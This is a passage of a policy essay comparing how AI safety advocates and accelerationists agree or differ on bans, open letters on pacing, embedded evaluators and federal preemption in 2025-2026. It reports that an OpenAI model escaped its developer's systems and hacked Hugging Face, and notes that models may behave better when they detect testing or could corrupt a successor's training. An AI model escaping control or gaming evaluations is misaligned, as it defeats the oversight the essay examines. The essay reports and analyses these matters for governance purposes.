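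On export controls, both sides want the United States to keep its lead over China, but for opposite purposes. Accelerationists want to win the race, while Amodei thinks the controls make a slowdown possible, which he would limit to the size of the lead. People who want American dominance can also argue for selling chips, to keep foreign customers dependent on American technology. Leicht wrote that Trump's allies in the technology industry had "defied pushes for stricter controls on exports to China". The administration agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China about a week before it published the Action Plan, and in December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. Safety advocates had welcomed the plan's section on enforcement, but the better enforcement applied to looser controls.

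National security can also justify stronger government intervention than accelerationists usually accept. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, although the June order disclaims any power to license models. Some safety advocates have wanted the government to be able to order such suspensions since SB 1047. But a government that acts only on security grounds could suspend a model for its hacking abilities, keep the evidence classified, and take no action against a model that deceives its developers.

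## Bans that both sides accept and bans that divide them

Both camps have accepted bans on some uses of AI, but they disagree about other bans, most of all one on superintelligence. President Trump's administration rejects mandatory licenses for AI models, but in May 2025 Trump signed a law that can send people to prison for publishing certain AI-generated images. A company can comply with a disclosure rule by publishing a vague document. A ban is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, so people who accept one concede more, at least if they wanted to do what it forbids.

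### Publishing sexual images without consent

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery". A forgery counts only if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from an authentic image. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image isn't a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is under 18.

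Websites and apps that host users' material must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, enforces this part.

The Act doesn't ban making the images. Someone who generates a fake nude of a colleague and shows it to nobody hasn't broken this law, and neither has the company whose model produced it.

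The Take It Down Act began with two teenagers, Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani, whose classmates used AI to fabricate nude images of them in 2023. *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms* (Chow, 2025) reports that Berry's mother went to Senator Ted Cruz, whose office drafted the bill. The Senate passed it unanimously and the House by 409 to 2. The two members who voted against it were Republicans, according to CBS News' *House passes "Take it Down Act"*.

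Organizations that disagree about AI regulation endorsed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act List of Supporting Organizations*, from the Senate Commerce Committee, has 124 entries, including the safety groups Encode Justice and Americans for Responsible Innovation as well as Meta, Google, Amazon, Elon Musk's X Corp. and the trade group TechNet. Later that year, Encode Justice sponsored California's SB 53, which TechNet opposed.

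Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI are not on the list. In its later program for Congress, Andreessen Horowitz argued that fraud committed with AI is still fraud, and that prosecutors should have the money and expertise to bring such cases. The Act fits that principle, but the firm didn't mention it. The best-known accelerationist investors therefore seem to have neither backed nor fought the law. Trump signed it, and his wife Melania campaigned for it. But his AI Action Plan, published two months later, included no concrete measures against the harm deepfakes do to women and children, as CFR's *Administration's AI Policy Should Prioritize Safety of Women and Girls* complained.

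Technology companies had a practical reason to accept the Act. Sunny Gandhi of Encode told Chow that it did not change Section 230, the law that protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. In a letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, Meta, Google, X Corp. and others blamed "bad actors" for misusing a beneficial technology, and the Act also puts most of the blame on those actors.

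The main objections concerned free expression, not the pace of AI. The criminal part has exceptions for consensual commercial pornography and matters of public concern, but the removal part doesn't, according to a critic quoted in Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions*. A person could try to get a lawful picture removed by claiming it was published without consent. The platform would have two days to decide, and the Act protects it if it removes too much in good faith, so it has a reason to delete the picture before checking the claim. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which represents victims of this abuse, declined to support the bill. Other critics feared that Trump would use his power over the FTC to threaten opponents.

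The major platforms had set up removal processes by the deadline of May 19, 2026, according to Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026), but advocates complained that nobody could see how the platforms decided what to remove. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites that week, Newsroom America reported. A drafting problem could still weaken the law. Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the removal section mentions "intimate visual depictions" but not "digital forgeries", so a court might decide that it covers only real images. That would exclude the kind of image that prompted the law, although the Act's definitions also support a reading that covers both.

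### Banning the tool

The European Union has gone further by banning "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into sexual ones. Around the start of 2026, people used Musk's chatbot Grok to undress real people, including children, in photographs. According to the technology writer Mike Masnick, Musk joined in by asking Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini, and only later warned that people who misused it would "suffer consequences".

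The European ban applies from December 2, 2026. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), it forbids companies to offer AI systems built to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also forbids systems that lack reasonable safety measures against making such content. This second rule affects developers of general image generators, who never intended to sell a nudification app. They can still build more capable models, but they have to add safeguards, and regulators or courts will have to decide which safeguards are reasonable.

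The ban was part of the Digital Omnibus, a law that also delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months (ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*). People who wanted lighter or tighter regulation could therefore support different parts of the same law, so its passage may reflect a bargain rather than agreement on the ban. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead work on the law, said he was proud that Parliament had "fought for the ban" (European Parliament's *AI Act*), which suggests that the ban met some resistance.

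In the United States, resistance was open. Musk's xAI sued in July 2026 to block a Minnesota law against nudification technology, although X Corp. had endorsed the federal Take It Down Act. Masnick, who is no admirer of Musk, thought the lawsuit was a good one because Minnesota had drafted its law far too broadly. Both laws aim to protect the same victims, but the federal one punishes people who publish the images while Minnesota's restricts the technology that makes them, so a company can sincerely support the first and still challenge the second in court.

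### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

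The American position was broader than the shared sentence. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) described the administration's view that a person should stay "in the loop" both for informing decisions on nuclear weapons and for executing them. The sentence that Xi accepted covers only the decision to use the weapons. It would allow an AI system to report incoming missiles to a president, which could all but determine the president's response.

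The sentence also provides no way to check compliance, and a later president could change the American policy behind it. Trump and Xi discussed the need for AI guardrails at their 2026 summit, but they don't appear to have added any detail to the nuclear commitment.

Biden and Xi's statement is only indirect evidence about the two camps in the dispute over AI's pace, because the two men led rival countries rather than either camp. Still, no prominent accelerationist appears to want AI to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams both ruled out autonomous control of them. Agreement came easily because nobody had to give up anything they were known to want.

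### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused to remove two limits from its contract. The contract barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's involvement. In February 2026 Claude was the only large language model authorized on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Fortune (2026), although OpenAI, Google and xAI also had contracts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on February 27 to remove the limits, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*.

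Amodei refused the day before the deadline, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He gave a different reason for each limit. He considered mass surveillance of Americans incompatible with democracy, even where legal. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

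Amodei thought autonomous weapons might eventually prove critical to national defense, but he objected to them because he considered current models too unreliable. He had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. An accelerationist who wants the best possible weapons could accept this limit for now, and Amodei might drop it once the models improved.

The Pentagon had threatened to cancel the contract, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use a wartime production law to force the company to remove its safeguards. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. The Pentagon applied the label anyway. A federal court in California found that one version of the label was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court voted two to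 one to uphold another version, made under a different law. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

This dispute over specific practices was only partly about pace. Amodei wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two limits hadn't slowed the armed forces' adoption of Claude. The Pentagon was defending its freedom to decide how to use what it had bought. Someone could support that freedom because they think a private company shouldn't overrule an elected government, and still want Congress to ban both uses. Most Republicans in the University of Maryland's 2026 survey favored a treaty against autonomous weapons.

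The companies' employees were divided too. More than a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking their employers to keep the same limits.

### A ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text, a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Governments would lift the prohibition only once scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it.

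The first condition puts the burden of proof on developers, because the ban stays as long as experts disagree widely about the danger, as they do now. Andreessen counts this sort of precaution among technology's enemies, so accelerationists would probably object most to the condition that reassures safety advocates.

The second condition lost some sympathetic readers. One commenter on Max Tegmark's post, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, would have signed a statement with only the first condition. The commenter noted that many people had opposed smallpox vaccination and seat belt laws, and didn't want polls to settle such a question. Others answered that the public could have a say without a direct vote.

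The signers were an unusual mix that included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. But people who disagree about nearly everything else in politics can still want AI to slow down. The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) took Bannon's support as a sign of unease about AI on the populist right, while people with Silicon Valley ties held influential posts in the Trump administration. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore came closest to combining the two camps' views. He wanted people to "rapidly develop" AI tools that cure diseases, but not machines smarter than people.

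None of the heads of the leading American AI companies signed the statement. Tegmark reported that an employee of one top company would have signed but feared for his career. An OpenAI employee refused because he found the statement too vague to turn into good law, with no agreed definition of superintelligence and no way to separate work on it from work on AI in general. He also feared that a prohibition would lead companies or countries to develop superintelligence in secret.

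Tegmark answered that the details could wait. Lawmakers first agreed to ban child pornography, he wrote, and experts later settled who counted as a child and what counted as pornography. The comparison helps him less than he suggests, because people unsure about borderline cases could still point to clear ones, and banning those didn't interfere with the rest of photography. Nobody has yet seen a superintelligence, and the same research might lead to a better medical tool or to the system Tegmark wants to prevent.

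Even the signers understood the text differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it a proposal for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense."

### Red lines without a list

A month earlier, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society manage, had urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines" with strong enforcement. Its organizers gave examples of what might be banned, including AI control of nuclear launches, mass surveillance and AI that copies itself without permission. But they endorsed no specific ban, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

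This approach drew signatures from people who build frontier AI, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The organizations that signed included PauseAI, which wants a moratorium, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer of large models. They endorsed the same text, but it contains no specific line, so nobody can tell whether they would accept the same lines.

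How much a ban restricts would depend on its details. One example would prohibit AI systems that can significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". If a manager's approval counts, a company could automate its research almost as it pleased. If only a regulator's approval counts, companies would effectively need a license for the most valuable research in the industry.

The organizers reported that participants at workshops in five countries independently raised the same six areas of risk, including cyberattacks, loss of control and children's safety, but this shows agreement only about topics. As of early December 2026, governments did not appear to have reached the agreement requested in the call.

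### Does a victim make the difference?

These cases suggest that both camps support a ban when it prohibits a specific use of AI with an identifiable victim and doesn't restrict capabilities research. In the earlier illustration, such a ban has a small cost c and a benefit b that doesn't depend on the chance of a catastrophe.

| Ban | Identifiable victim? | Leaves capability research alone? | Result |
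|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing sexual images without consent | Yes | Yes | Broad agreement |
| Tools that make such images | Yes | Yes, but may require safeguards | Law in the EU, lawsuit in Minnesota |
| AI deciding to use nuclear weapons | No particular person | Yes | The US and China agreed |
| Mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | Not in advance | Yes | Anthropic and the Pentagon in court |
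| Superintelligence | No particular person | No | Company heads stayed away |
| Chatbots for everyone under 18 | Yes | Yes | Disagreement |

The explanation fits the first and fifth rows well but fails elsewhere. The nuclear statement succeeded without an identifiable victim, and the dispute over chatbots continues even though the victims are children.

In May 2025, The Federalist's *Congress Should Extend The Take It Down Act With These 3 Rules* called for restricting generative AI products to adults, citing a chatbot that had allegedly persuaded a child to take his own life. Andreessen Horowitz opposes blanket bans for minors. It quoted California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed one such proposal, arguing that young people couldn't prepare for a world full of AI if the law kept them from using it.

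Unlike fake nudes, chatbots have legitimate uses for many of the people the ban would affect. A teenager may want help with algebra, and a company may want the teenager as a customer. The Pentagon likewise wanted the uses that Anthropic withheld, or at least the freedom to choose them. Nobody in either camp speaks for people who post fake nudes of their classmates, and no government has asked to let AI start a nuclear war. Both camps seem to accept a ban when nobody in either camp openly wants something the ban would take away. This explanation fits all six cases better than whether the practice has a victim, but six cases are few, and it needs to be tested on others.

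This may also explain why the Take It Down Act had few immediate successors. Six months after Trump signed it, other federal bills on AI harms were struggling to gain similar support, according to Brookings' *Addressing overlooked AI harms beyond the TAKE IT DOWN Act*.

Narrower rules for chatbots have better prospects than a ban. Andreessen Horowitz would bar children under 13 from AI services unless their parents consent, and give parents of teenagers control over settings and hours of use. It would also require companies to have procedures for users who talk about suicide, and to tell minors clearly that they are talking to an AI. The organizers of the *Global Call* suggested, as an example, that governments might prohibit AI from passing itself off as human. An accelerationist investor and a group of safety advocates have thus separately proposed much the same rule, at least for minors.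 When members of Congress later tried to override state AI laws, child safety was one of the exceptions they discussed.

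## The open letters and the slowdown dispute of 2026

Most of the agreements described so far avoided the question of pace. In July 2026 the AI industry began to argue about it openly, in two letters published four days apart. In the first, technology companies including OpenAI asked the US government not to restrict open weights, meaning the release of a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify it. In the second, which OpenAI also endorsed, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the government to help create a way to slow AI down.

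The US government had recently shown that it could hold back a model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. Then, in July, an OpenAI model got out of the company's systems and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

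### The letter for open weights

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the full text of the first letter, dated July 24. Twenty-five companies and groups signed at the start, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that these three would gain most from a crackdown on open models. The software developer Simon Willison counted 235 signers on August 2 (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026). By the next day there were more than 270, including OpenAI, Google, Elon Musk's SpaceX and Andreessen Horowitz, the best-known accelerationist investor, but Anthropic still had not signed.

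The signers argued that open models let a factory or a hospital adapt AI to its own needs without paying a frontier developer for every task or depending on a single supplier. They conceded that a developer loses control of a model once it releases the weights, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they wrote that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. If everyone relied on a few closed models, a flaw in one could do widespread damage, and outsiders would have no way to find it first.

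They asked for more computing power for startups and researchers, shared datasets and tests, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, as a legitimate technique, but accepted that the law should deal with "unlawful efforts" to extract value from closed models.

Anthropic published a reply three days later, which Willison quoted. Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than America's, and that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", but wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", so neither side was asking for a ban. Both sides also wanted to stop some distillation, though the signers' test was whether it was unlawful and Amodei's was whether it was industrial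 in scale. The signers might accept a company training its model on millions of answers it has paid for, while Amodei might not.

### The letter for a way to slow down

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted all of the second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Its signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow the whole frontier. The signers therefore didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, but asked the US government to back an international effort to create "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

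The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the signatures in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day, July 28. It had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employees accounted for 533, OpenAI employees for 330, Google employees for 191 and Meta employees for 62. Willison put the total at 1,324 on August 2. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the startup Thinking Machines. Mowshowitz noted that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

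The signers were still a small part of the workforce. Andrew Trask used headcounts from LinkedIn to estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Many of the rest may not have heard about the letter in time, so these figures don't show how many disagreed.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) compared the different positions that the two companies with the most signers had taken in June. Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily stop AI development if necessary. OpenAI said that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace. Both companies endorsed the July request, which fits both positions because its signers want a government to provide the option of a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing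 belief among AI developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no company could risk going first.

### Can someone support both letters?

OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon signed the first letter, and some of their employees signed the second. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, also signed the first, and one person who worked there signed the second.

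The requests are compatible in principle. Someone can want hospitals to have open models that are a year behind the best ones, and also want a way to slow the best ones down. The requests conflict if open models catch up, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. A slowdown that exempted open models would fail as soon as one of them could do AI research well. Distillation makes that failure more likely because it helps other developers catch up while the leading ones slow down.

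OpenAI wrote that it hoped to work on pacing with "the open-source community", which leaves the problem for later. The first letter rules out only "premature" restrictions. A supporter of both letters would have to say when a restriction stops being premature, and neither letter specifies when that is.

### What the signers wanted

Seventy of the first day's signers left public comments, which give different and sometimes conflicting reasons for the same request. The last column of the table is inferred from each comment.

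| Signer | Comment | A version this person might reject |
|---|---|---|
| Joshua Achiam, OpenAI | Doesn't know what form the tools should take, and hopes they won't be "expansive or excessive" | Licenses for most AI research |
| Danny Sawyer, Google | Pacing will be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good without proper care | Limits that a government invents during a crisis |
| John Schulman, Thinking Machines | Companies should start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved | A plan that waits for Washington |
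| Francesca Surraco, Anthropic | The risks are too serious for voluntary commitments, so binding regulation should come now | A voluntary scheme |
| Dylan Moore, OpenAI | The United States should keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advance | A slowdown that China doesn't join |
| Luke Drago, Thinking Machines | Many proposals for a pause put control of AI in too few hands | One powerful body in charge of the frontier |
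| Brandon Houghton, OpenAI | Rules that cover only public models would push the most advanced work out of sight | Limits on releases alone |

Sawyer's comment is the most surprising, since he expected pacing to be hard and possibly harmful. He signed because he wanted anyone who attempts it anyway to have studied it first. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think progress was dangerously fast yet, while Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". All three could sign because the request is only to prepare.

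This is close to what Sunstein described, but the agreement is looser than in most of his examples, such as people accepting a speed limit of 60 miles an hour. Schulman and Surraco haven't even agreed on whether the mechanism should be compulsory.

At least one signer, an OpenAI employee known as viemccoy, addressed "my accelerationist followers" in remarks that Mowshowitz quoted. viemccoy opposed stopping AI and promised to fight a permanent pause or a "bureaucratic hell" of impossible requirements, but thought a chance to coordinate now could reduce the risk of unlikely but terrible outcomes. Joseph Krisciunas, also of OpenAI, called his endorsement "conflicted". He opposed regulatory capture and was wary of how any government might use such powerful technology.

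Dean Ball signed too. He had opposed California's SB 1047 and later drafted much of Trump's AI Action Plan, and by July 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He wrote that he didn't know whether or when it might be necessary to slow AI down, but that having no plan for doing so would be "negligent". He may not have changed his mind about regulation. In 2024 he and Daniel Kokotajlo had proposed disclosure on the grounds that nobody knew how capable AI would become, and the same uncertainty is a reason to prepare a plan but not use it until the facts are clearer.

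The letter's signers were self-selected, and all of them worked in the AI industry, nearly half at Anthropic. A few were skeptical of regulation, but that doesn't make the letter an agreement between safety advocates and accelerationists. None of the prominent signers is from Andreessen Horowitz or Leading the Future.

### Is an option to slow down a practice?

This request is not specific enough to count as a practice, because no one could check compliance with it. The signers named no tool, deadline or agency, so the government could fund a conference on pacing and claim to have done what they asked. Lauren Deason of Meta signed but noted that people would need "much more clarity" about what pacing means.

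Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, complained that the vagueness was misleading, because a reader could take "emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes break out and hack a company, while a signer could mean machines that replace humanity. He also doubted that "security measures" would help against AI that keeps improving itself. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous "on purpose" but defended it, arguing that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures. Both may be right, since the wording got people to sign but left unclear what they would do if a slowdown became a real proposal.

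The request is still worth something, even to someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely. In the earlier illustration, the doubtful person put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, which was far too low to justify a six-month pause. Suppose this person expects one of two things to happen. Either new evidence will raise the estimate to 20%, or it will fall to zero. For these to average 0.1%, the alarming evidence must have a 0.5% chance of appearing. If it did appear, the pause would be worth

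20% × 20% × 10,000 = 400 days

against a cost of 180, for a net gain of 220. Having the option is therefore worth 0.5% × 220, or 1.1 days of progress, to the doubtful person today.

But once the tools exist, a government might use them without good reason and waste 180 days. The doubtful person should want the option only if the chance of this is below 1.1 ÷ 180, or about 0.6%. The worried person thinks the pause is worth the delay and can tolerate a much higher chance of misuse. For people who doubt the danger, the choice therefore depends mostly on whether they trust governments not to misuse the tools. Achiam and Krisciunas both worried about such misuse.

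The request could become a practice with more detail. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI suggested starting with disclosure about frontier training, models used internally and the pace of progress. Dawn Song of Meta, who thought the world might never need deliberate pacing, wanted any limits to be based on measured risks, not arbitrary thresholds. A government could turn either suggestion into a rule, but some signers would probably then withdraw their support.

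### Amodei's essay and the replies

In July, Amodei asked for the option to slow down. On September 4, in a letter hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of state AI laws called on companies to coordinate their pace. Days later, an Anthropic employee publicly resigned and warned of disaster. By September 12, Amodei wanted to use the option he had asked for, and wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

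The attack on Hugging Face was one of Amodei's reasons for calling for a slowdown. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported his fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers and keeping control of them. He feared the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

Amodei proposed three steps:

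1. Each company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee.
2. Democratic countries coordinate on safety standards.
3. Those countries try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as well.

Sarah Heck, his company's public policy chief, also demanded a law that would require testing and let the government block unsafe models.

Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", though Anthropic rents data centers from him. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, listed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who agreed.

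Others saw a commercial motive. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. Albergotti (2026) suggested in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. These suspicions are reasonable, since a slowdown would save the leading companies money and might protect their lead. But if outside evaluators find dangerous faults, the public benefits regardless of what Amodei hoped to gain by inviting them.

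Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies use, rejected the whole idea. Three days after the essay, he and Amodei spoke at a conference in San Francisco, where Huang said, "Run as fast as you can," according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Abril's *Anthropic CEO renews call for AI slowdown as Nvidia’s urges acceleration* (2026) reported that Altman called for more rigorous security measures at the same event.

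David Sacks replied that companies that wanted to slow down could do so without Washington. OpenAI, for example, had said in August that it would slow the development of its Astra model because of worries about cybersecurity. But Sacks's answer works only for a company acting alone, which would mostly just fall behind its competitors. Companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, a problem that Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI both mentioned when they signed the July letter. Companies that wanted to coordinate would therefore need at least Washington's permission.

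### Evaluators inside the companies

A company could start only the first of Amodei's three steps immediately. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei acknowledged that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The writer Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report isn't necessarily complete.

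Outsiders had usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that isn't enough. A company may use a model internally long before selling it, and a misaligned model could do harm then, for example by corrupting its successor's training. The risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. And a model that can detect that it is being tested may behave better than usual. The model that attacked Hugging Face was still in development, so a test of the final version could not have prevented the attack.

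Anthropic went first, announcing on October 15 that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees had company equipment, desks and internal tools. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as one requirement, so evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

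OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice but concluded that the terms fell short of what Altman promised in September. The table compares the best-documented arrangement at each company.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, data, monitoring records and researchers, according to what the evaluation needs |
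| Duration | Permanent, as Anthropic described its pledge | Four months |
| Subject | The risks of building Anthropic's models | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Publication | METR publishes its results | Apollo publishes two reports |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them for some sensitive findings | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |

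The description of Anthropic's access as permanent comes from Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

One of Apollo's terms could significantly restrict what it reports. If an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that managers skipped a safety check, Apollo can't publish this unless it finds independent proof or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers might not learn what information is missing.

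METR's work at OpenAI is broader in one respect, because METR can choose what to investigate within the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. It will look for misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests missed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. OpenAI presented the four agreements as its way of meeting the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. Mowshowitz reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

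By early December the evaluators had started work at both companies but had published little. If Apollo's team takes the full four months, it will finish in March 2027 at the earliest. According to Anthropic, METR had already carried out several reviews of the company's risk reports over the previous year, so readers will be able to see whether closer access changes METR's conclusions.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warned against treating access itself as the achievement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly said that embedding evaluators may "not amount to much" if they have too little access or money, or if companies ignore their findings when deciding what to build. Even if an evaluator reports that a model is unsafe, the company still decides whether to release it.

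### Did the camps move?

Some powerful people changed sides in 2026 on the central question of whether to slow AI development, but the two camps' positions seem not to have changed. Amodei, who had thought a pause made little sense, asked for a slowdown. Altman joined him, although OpenAI's president was still a major donor to Leading the Future. Huang, Sacks and Palihapitiya, who opposed a slowdown, gave no sign of changing their minds.

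Agreement on outside checks may have grown a little. Two weeks after Huang told people to run as fast as they could, Nvidia signed the White House accord, which promised an outside auditor or evaluator. Trump, who had called the advocates of a slowdown a conspiracy, signed too. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", so neither man had accepted a slower pace, but both had accepted that outsiders would examine how companies control their models. Few accelerationists had been asking for that a year earlier.

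They gave up little with this concession. Nvidia earns its money mainly from chips, so an audit of its models is a small burden, and the accord's auditor needs far less access than METR has at Anthropic. The practice also became weaker as more people accepted it. Amodei offered evaluators permanent access like an employee's, OpenAI arranged selected access for a few months, and the accord requires only that an outsider check the company's controls. Sacks could accept all three versions because in each case the company chooses to let the evaluators in.

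The camps still disagree about whether safety practices should be compulsory. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and listed what Anthropic had already done voluntarily to follow them. A company that voluntarily invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave, and it can't make its competitors invite them.

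## The attempted bargain in the US Congress

An act of Congress could make every frontier developer accept outside checks, including companies that would never invite them. Accelerationists want Congress to preempt state AI laws. In 2025 several people proposed a trade in which safety advocates would get federal safety rules for frontier developers and accelerationists would be free of many state rules.

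Much of the argument in Congress has been about how strict, how broad and how long-lasting preemption should be. A federal "floor" sets minimum duties and lets states add to them, while a "ceiling" stops states from adding any. Preemption can cover all state AI laws or only a few subjects, and it can be permanent or expire after some years.

### A moratorium with nothing in return

The first attempt was a provision in the budget bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. It would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and it offered safety advocates nothing in return. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, defended the moratorium, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it "blanket immunity" for technology companies, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. In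 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

The vote was lopsided because a ten-year moratorium threatened the different laws that child safety groups, labor unions and safety advocates wanted. Obernolte and Trahan later wrote the main bills that offered something in exchange.

### The case for an early settlement

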